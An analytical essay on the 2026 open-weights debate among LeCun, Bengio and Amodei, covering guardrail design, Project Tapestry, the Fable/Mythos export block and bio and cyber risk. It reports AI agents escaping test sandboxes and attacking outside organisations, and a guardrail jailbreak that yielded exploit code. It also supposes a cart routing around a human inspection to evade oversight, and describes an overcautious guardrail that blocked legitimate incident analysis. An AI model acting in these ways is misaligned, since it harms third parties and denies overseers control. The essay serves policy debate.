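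This is better than discouraging bad behavior with a penalty. If the engineers had added 10 seconds to the score of any route that passed too close, the waiting room would have scored 50 and won.

But the guardrail applies to what the system predicts, and the patient may move in a way it did not predict. It also covers only what the engineers thought of. Suppose a nurse in the corridor intends to stop the cart and inspect it for ten minutes. If the world model is good enough to predict this, the corridor route now takes 660 seconds, so the cart takes the lift instead. It has avoided human oversight without breaking its guardrail and without any desire for power, which is the problem Bengio described in 2023. LeCun can add a guardrail against avoiding inspections, and then others as new problems appear, but he has not shown how engineers would know that the list was complete.

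Bengio would rather remove the goals, and has proposed "Scientist AI", a system trained only to predict what is true. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, compared it to the laws of physics, which yield predictions without preferring any outcome. Its training data would label verified facts differently from mere claims, so that users could ask what the system takes to be true and not just what a person would say. In Fortune (2026), he said this work had made him "very confident" that AI without hidden goals was possible.

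LeCun and Yoshua Bengio argued in February 2026, after Bengio spoke at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces LeCun's reply, in which he said that no system could do anything useful without an objective and called his own recommendation "the exact opposite of Yoshua's". They agreed that language models were intrinsically unsafe. LeCun's reason, quoted in the same paper, was that these models have no objectives and "merely emulate the humans" who wrote their training text.

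That reason applies better to a model trained only to predict text than to the agents of 2026. Developers now also train models by scoring their results, as LeCun himself explained to Manyika, and this can teach a model to pursue a task. His objection to Bengio is also too broad, because a program can be useful without preferring any outcome, as weather forecasting programs are.

Bengio acknowledged to the podcast host Wiblin that the world is demanding agents with goals, and suggested using a predictor without goals to check what those agents propose to do. This makes his design fairly similar to LeCun's, since both predict the consequences of an action and block it if they are unacceptable. LeCun would build the prediction and guardrails into the machine that pursues the goal, while Bengio would have an independent system do the checking. Bengio's arrangement seems safer if the agent might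 be untrustworthy, but it relies on a predictor that nobody has yet shown to work at the scale of the leading models.

Neither design settles what happens when anyone can edit the weights. LeCun's guarantee is that the machine must obey its guardrails, but anyone who downloads the whole system can delete gᵢ from the problem, and the cart will go through the waiting room. The world model, which is the expensive part, will work just as well afterwards. Removing guardrails might be easier than with a language model, where they are learned behaviors spread through the weights and an attacker has to train them away. Keeping the guardrails separate from the world model also helps honest users, who could check whether a guardrail was present by reading the code.

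LeCun's design therefore addresses accidents much better than misuse. For misuse he relies on good AI policing bad AI, and on law. He still wants rules "whenever AI is deployed and may have a big impact on people's rights", as CFA Institute (2026) quotes him. A hospital that removed its cart's guardrail would answer to a regulator, but the rules would not deter a criminal group.

### Project Tapestry

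LeCun's answer to Meta's retreat is Project Tapestry, a plan for many institutions to train one open model together. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition with more than 200 member organisations, launched it in April 2026 and made LeCun its chief science adviser. About 30 researchers and partners planned the work in Paris in May.

On 23 June LeCun presented the idea at the United Nations in New York. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) includes a transcript. He proposed that each country digitise its own cultural material and help train a global model without handing that material over. Anyone could adapt the model, and he thought it might outperform closed models because, as he explained in Paris in July, so much valuable data is private. He also repeated his comparison between AI assistants and the press, and dismissed security arguments for limiting access to AI.

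The method is federated training. Each party starts with the same model, trains it on its own data, and sends back only the changes to the weights. A server averages the changes and the cycle begins again. With two parties, A and B, and a model of only two weights, one round might look like this:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| A's change | +0.10 | −0.04 |
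| B's change | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| Average change | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| New shared model | 0.54 | −0.18 |

Sending the billions of weights in a real model is slow. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights come to 200 gigabytes, which take nearly half an hour to send over a one-gigabit-per-second line. Computers in a single data centre can combine their changes after every training step, but distant sites have to train alone for long stretches, and their models diverge. In the project's first experiments, reported in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, halving the number of merges without changing the total amount of training made the result about a third worse.

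Keeping the data local doesn't make it entirely private either, because an attacker can sometimes work backwards from the changes to the data. In the table, A knows the average change to the first weight and its own change, so it can calculate B's: 2 × 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.02. This gets harder with more parties, and encryption can hide individual changes from the server. The technical website for the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* assigns leakage and "secure aggregation" of this kind to a provisional work group. But according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), the planners also want maintainers to review each party's changes and undo bad ones. Encrypted changes are hard to review, so the project may have to give up some privacy or some oversight.

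Contributions will also be unequal. Suppose A has three times as much data as B, so the server counts A's changes three times as heavily. The second weight then falls to −0.21 instead of rising to −0.18. Whether B gets the rise it wanted therefore depends on how much influence the rules give each participant. The Alliance plans to centralise the technical work of combining changes, under governance that it has yet to build. Christopher Nguyễn of the company Aitomatic told the Paris workshop that the architecture itself should prevent "capture", so that nobody could take the model away from a participant. A downloaded copy does provide that protection, but it gives B no say over the next version.

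By September 2026 the project had produced a modest first result. Organisations in India, Australia and the United States trained and tuned shared models at four sites, and no training data left any site. Training continued when a site lost its connection. The Indian site, which had better equipment, finished early and merged only a couple of updates from its Australian partner, so it learned little from the collaboration.

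Another finding matters more for LeCun's politics. Further training on culturally specific texts changed a model's answers to surveys about values, but did not significantly change its behavior in open-ended use. LeCun's argument for diverse assistants assumes that people can cheaply give a base model different values. His own project's first evidence goes against that assumption, though one early experiment can't refute it and other kinds of training may do better. The Alliance published the result under the heading "What didn't work", and made closing the gap between survey answers and behavior a goal of the next stage.

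### Sun's servers and the cost of a model

LeCun told the UN audience that open platforms would win anyway. In the late 1990s, he said, anyone starting an internet service had to buy proprietary machines and software from companies such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years cheap standard hardware running open software had "completely wiped out" these products, because it was cheaper, more secure and easier to adapt. (He also named Dell, which is odd, since Dell did very well out of selling the cheap standard hardware.)

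The history is broadly right, but it doesn't support LeCun's conclusion. Google and Facebook built their services on Linux, the open operating system that displaced Sun's. Open server software made it cheaper to start a website, but a few companies still came to control much of what people read.

In July 2026 sceptics raised a different objection, that a frontier model costs far more to make than Linux or PyTorch did. A volunteer with an ordinary computer can fix one fault in Linux, and the repair may last for decades, whereas the developer of a frontier model must pay for the whole training run up front and pay again for the next generation. Federated training divides this cost among partners but doesn't reduce it. Twenty partners could split a $500 million run at $25 million each, but a country that pays nothing can still download the open weights, so each partner has a reason to let the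 others pay.

Linux had a similar problem, and hardware companies solved part of it by paying programmers, because free software helped them sell machines. Chip makers could support Tapestry for a similar reason, since they gain when more institutions train models. LeCun listed IBM, Nvidia, AMD and Intel among its participants. Their support would also make the shared model depend on corporate strategy once more, though on several companies instead of one. For now the project expects to start from an open model that somebody else trained. Its roadmap schedules a small model of its own for the end of 2026 and a frontier-scale effort for summer 2027 at the earliest, if the partners can find the computing power, data and money.

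## Access limits, Chinese models and the quarrel with Anthropic, June to December 2026

### The block on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released its most capable model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong guardrails. Mythos 5 had fewer guardrails, and only vetted organisations that defend against cyberattacks could use it. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

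The government did not publish the order. An official confirmed to reporters that it came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* names a 2018 export law as the order's likely basis. The law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, though the department had never used the law so broadly.

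The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got around Fable's guardrails and made it find flaws in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replied that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. LeCun had used the same kind of argument, about marginal risk, to defend open models. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

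LeCun attacked the block at a Paris trade fair, even though it hurt a company he had often criticised. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he compared it to banning the printing press, which had let everyone read the Bible and "made people smarter". "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said. The comparison fits ordinary users, who lost a source of knowledge. But someone who reads a book about picking locks still has to learn the skill, whereas Mythos can find a flaw in a program and write the attack itself.

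The episode is good evidence for LeCun's warning about depending on closed American systems. A company in Paris or Nairobi lost the model overnight because of an order it couldn't read, while anyone running a downloaded model could keep using it. The Chinese company Zhipu launched its open model GLM-5.2 the next day and cited the block as proof that American models were unreliable. Zhipu's shares rose 33 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*.

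However, Anthropic's older models stayed available, and LeCun didn't expect the block to have much effect. The block also came from a government, while he usually warns about companies. Governments can also stop future open releases. Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026) that Beijing was considering export limits on Chinese open models. The draft rules China published in October exempted technology already public through open-source releases, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026).

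### Kimi K3 and Amodei's statement

On 16 July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. It published the weights on 27 July. American officials accused Moonshot of distillation, meaning that it had trained K3 on the outputs of a stronger model, Fable. Moonshot denied it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the accusation weak and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable had come out too late to have made much difference.

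Some officials wanted to restrict Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 they had considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who disliked regulation blocked those plans, but Kimi K3 revived the effort. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, adds that the options included sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese firms. These measures would not have applied to American open models, but the best open models were Chinese.

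Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies answered on 24 July with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They admitted that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. But they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, and more than 200 organisations eventually signed. Anthropic did not. Neither did LeCun's AMI Labs, though as a French company it had no obvious reason to join a letter about American leadership.

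David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". The evidence for this charge was better than in 2023. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security in pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. The two accounts broadly agree, though anonymous sources may have an interest in the dispute.

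Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. The company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", he wrote, and open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He said a ban on Chinese models would protect American companies from competition without stopping criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for three other measures:

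- the United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- it should act against industrial-scale distillation;
- all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release.

His denial and the press reports can both be true, because a company can lobby against Chinese developers without lobbying against open weights. But the first two measures would make good open models scarcer, and Just Security's article calls Anthropic's position an indirect way of eliminating its main open competitors. Amodei says his main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI, whether or not it publishes the weights. That is a reason to limit chips even if nobody released an open model, but it doesn't reduce the commercial benefit to Anthropic.

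The administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. In August, a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said limits on the use of Chinese models were "still being negotiated separately".

### Whether a testing duty would be a ban

Amodei's third measure matters most for LeCun's argument because it would apply to open models from every country. As under California's SB 1047, a closed developer could rely on its guardrails to pass the test, while an open developer would have to show that its model is safe without them. An open model that could give criminals serious help with cyberattacks would probably fail. The test would then effectively ban open releases above a certain level of ability, even though the law would treat both kinds of developer alike.

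Amodei admits in the July statement that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open weights. In June, according to Coin Insider, he called for the government to have the power to block or reverse releases that fail an audit. Governments cannot reverse an open release, so they would have to block it in advance.

He would say that this depends on the results. He praises proposals that exempt weaker models entirely, and he wants tests to show whether open models are riskier. This is reasonable if developers can find some way to pass the tests. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute removed texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data. The model resisted extensive later training on the subject and lost little of its general ability. But it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and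 it was small by today's standards. The method would probably work less well for cyberattacks, because finding flaws in software is part of ordinary programming.

A test also restrains only developers who obey it. If the United States bars a Chinese model that fails, American hospitals will lose access to it, but criminals will download it anyway. Amodei himself raised this objection to a ban. He accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons. Without a global agreement, the law could stop an American company from publishing weights while a Chinese company publishes a similar model. That would do little for safety and leave the West without the open platform LeCun wants.

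Bengio still recognises both sides of this trade-off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which he chaired, describes large benefits of open weights for research and for people with few resources. It also repeats his earlier warnings that safeguards can be removed and that released copies cannot be recalled.

### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

LeCun repeated his point about laboratory work to the UN audience in June, saying that finding a recipe for a biological weapon was "relatively easy" but building one was "incredibly complicated".

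The best experiment so far partly supports LeCun. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which one group of beginners had language models and another had only the internet for laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Few people in either group finished the whole sequence, and the difference was not statistically significant. Those with language models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though this could have been chance. Other researchers found that models helped novices much more on written biology problems.

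In mid-2025, knowing how to do the work was still much easier than doing it. By December 2026 the models from that time were more than a year old, and the result for beginners may not apply to a trained biologist who lacks only one piece of knowledge. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with ordinary materials, whereas defending against it would take years even in the best case. LeCun's argument about difficulty does not resolve this concern, because one success could be enough.

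His argument about cyberattacks is stronger. He says a system that can detect weaknesses can also help its owner fix them. A good example came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face asked a closed American model to analyse the attack, but the model's guardrails wrongly flagged the request as hacking and blocked it. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and, The Next Web reports, used it to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. About 100 cybersecurity leaders had similarly complained that the Fable block took the best models away from defenders.

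Still, finding a flaw is much faster than fixing it on every computer that has it, so it matters how far open models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

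During that time, the owner of a closed model can give software makers early access, as Anthropic does through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they can fix their products first. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in hospital software in January, the maker releases a fix in February, and the slowest hospitals install it in September. If open models can find the same flaw seven months later, in August, attackers have one month to use it against those hospitals. With a lag of three months, they have five. Even seven months would probably be too short to develop a vaccine against a new virus and distribute it widely.

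### What AI can do and whether it would escape

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also got onto the open internet during testing and attacked the systems of three organisations. Just Security's article says that neither company discovered the breaches until days or weeks afterwards.

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called these incidents "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test agents. He may well be right that the agents had no wish to be free. But Bengio's 2023 argument required only a system that pursues its task in ways its makers did not intend, and agents that attack outsiders while doing what they were asked fit that description fairly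 well.

If the remedy is better sandboxes, open weights make it harder to apply. A few companies can improve their test environments, and regulators can inspect them, but nobody can ensure that everyone who downloads an equally capable agent runs it in a good sandbox, or in any sandbox.

On 12 October LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction because present systems were not clever enough to control humanity. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he said that AI only reproduces knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software. He added that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers. This is true of a closed model, but anyone who has a model's weights can undo that fine-tuning.

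LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is a large concession, because he said in 2023 that language models could not plan or truly reason. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. A program that can do more than a day of skilled work has to do something very like planning.

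METR's tasks are mostly software, so its results do not refute LeCun's claim that no AI could match a cat at learning about the physical world. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he still said language models would never reach humanlike intelligence. He may be right, but an AI system doesn't need to understand the physical world as well as a cat does to break into a computer. Software is also one of the two fields in which he now accepts that AI does more than repeat what people know.

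LeCun's claim that AI is too weak to be dangerous is becoming less convincing, so his case depends more and more on people building and running it well. Still, this evidence doesn't prove that AI would escape human control. METR measures ability, and a very able system might still accept being switched off. The July incidents show that the companies' containment failed, but not that a system would resist people trying to stop it.

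### The attack of 22 November

On 22 November LeCun responded on X to a clip of Amodei testifying before the US Congress. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, quotes him as writing that "Dario's spiel since GPT-2" had always been to exaggerate the risks so that the law would forbid open models "and he would stay in control". He compared this to the Ottoman Empire banning the printing press for Arabic. (Historians dispute whether the sultans ever did so. Kathryn Schwartz argued in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) that the evidence is thin.)

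The clip was more than three years old and came from a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, according to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网. Amodei told the senators that a company can monitor a model it controls, change its behavior and cut off a user, but that after an uncontrolled release "it's entirely out of your hands". He said this would lead somewhere very dangerous. That is an argument against releasing powerful weights, and LeCun is right that Amodei has made it for years. But the signatories of the industry letter accept its factual part, and Amodei does not ask for a law against open models in the passage that 观察者网 quotes.

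The release of GPT-2 partly supports LeCun's case. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019, when Amodei was one of its research leaders, but published only a smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to produce deceptive text. The next day, New Scientist called the fears exaggerated. Researchers at Cornell later had people rate how credible the models' writing was. A medium-sized version, which OpenAI released in August, scored 6.72 out of 10 and the full model 6.91, so holding back the full model probably prevented very little.

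But OpenAI published the full weights of GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing the model. A company that wanted to make open models illegal is unlikely to have released its own. The delay fits better with honest caution that turned out to be excessive, and it is a good reason not to trust predictions of danger too easily. It doesn't show that the same caution is excessive for models that find and exploit software flaws.

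LeCun has also given conflicting accounts of Amodei's motives. While still at Meta he wrote that Amodei was either dishonest or so convinced of his own superiority that he thought only he should have access to AI. In October he told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", and that warning people AI could kill them was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". In November he described the warnings as a long-running plan to gain control. Someone can believe a danger is real and also profit from warning about it, but calling the warnings a delusion conflicts with calling them a plan, and LeCun has not offered evidence that would show which is right. Nor has he offered evidence for his claim that Amodei left OpenAI because he would not have control there.

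LeCun added that effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has long taken extinction risk seriously, "basically owns Anthropic". The company does have connections to the movement. Its president, Amodei's sister Daniela, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two charities close to effective altruism. Amodei denies being an adherent. The movement does not literally own Anthropic, which had just sold shares to the public.

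That sale, an $81 billion offering the week before LeCun's post, made Anthropic's commercial interest plainer. Anthropic may lose a Claude customer whenever a business adopts a good open model. LeCun has an interest too, since AMI gains if investors lose faith in language models. Kitson also describes AMI as an open-source company. If so, a law against open releases could bind it as well. According to Faisal, Amodei had not replied publicly by 25 November.
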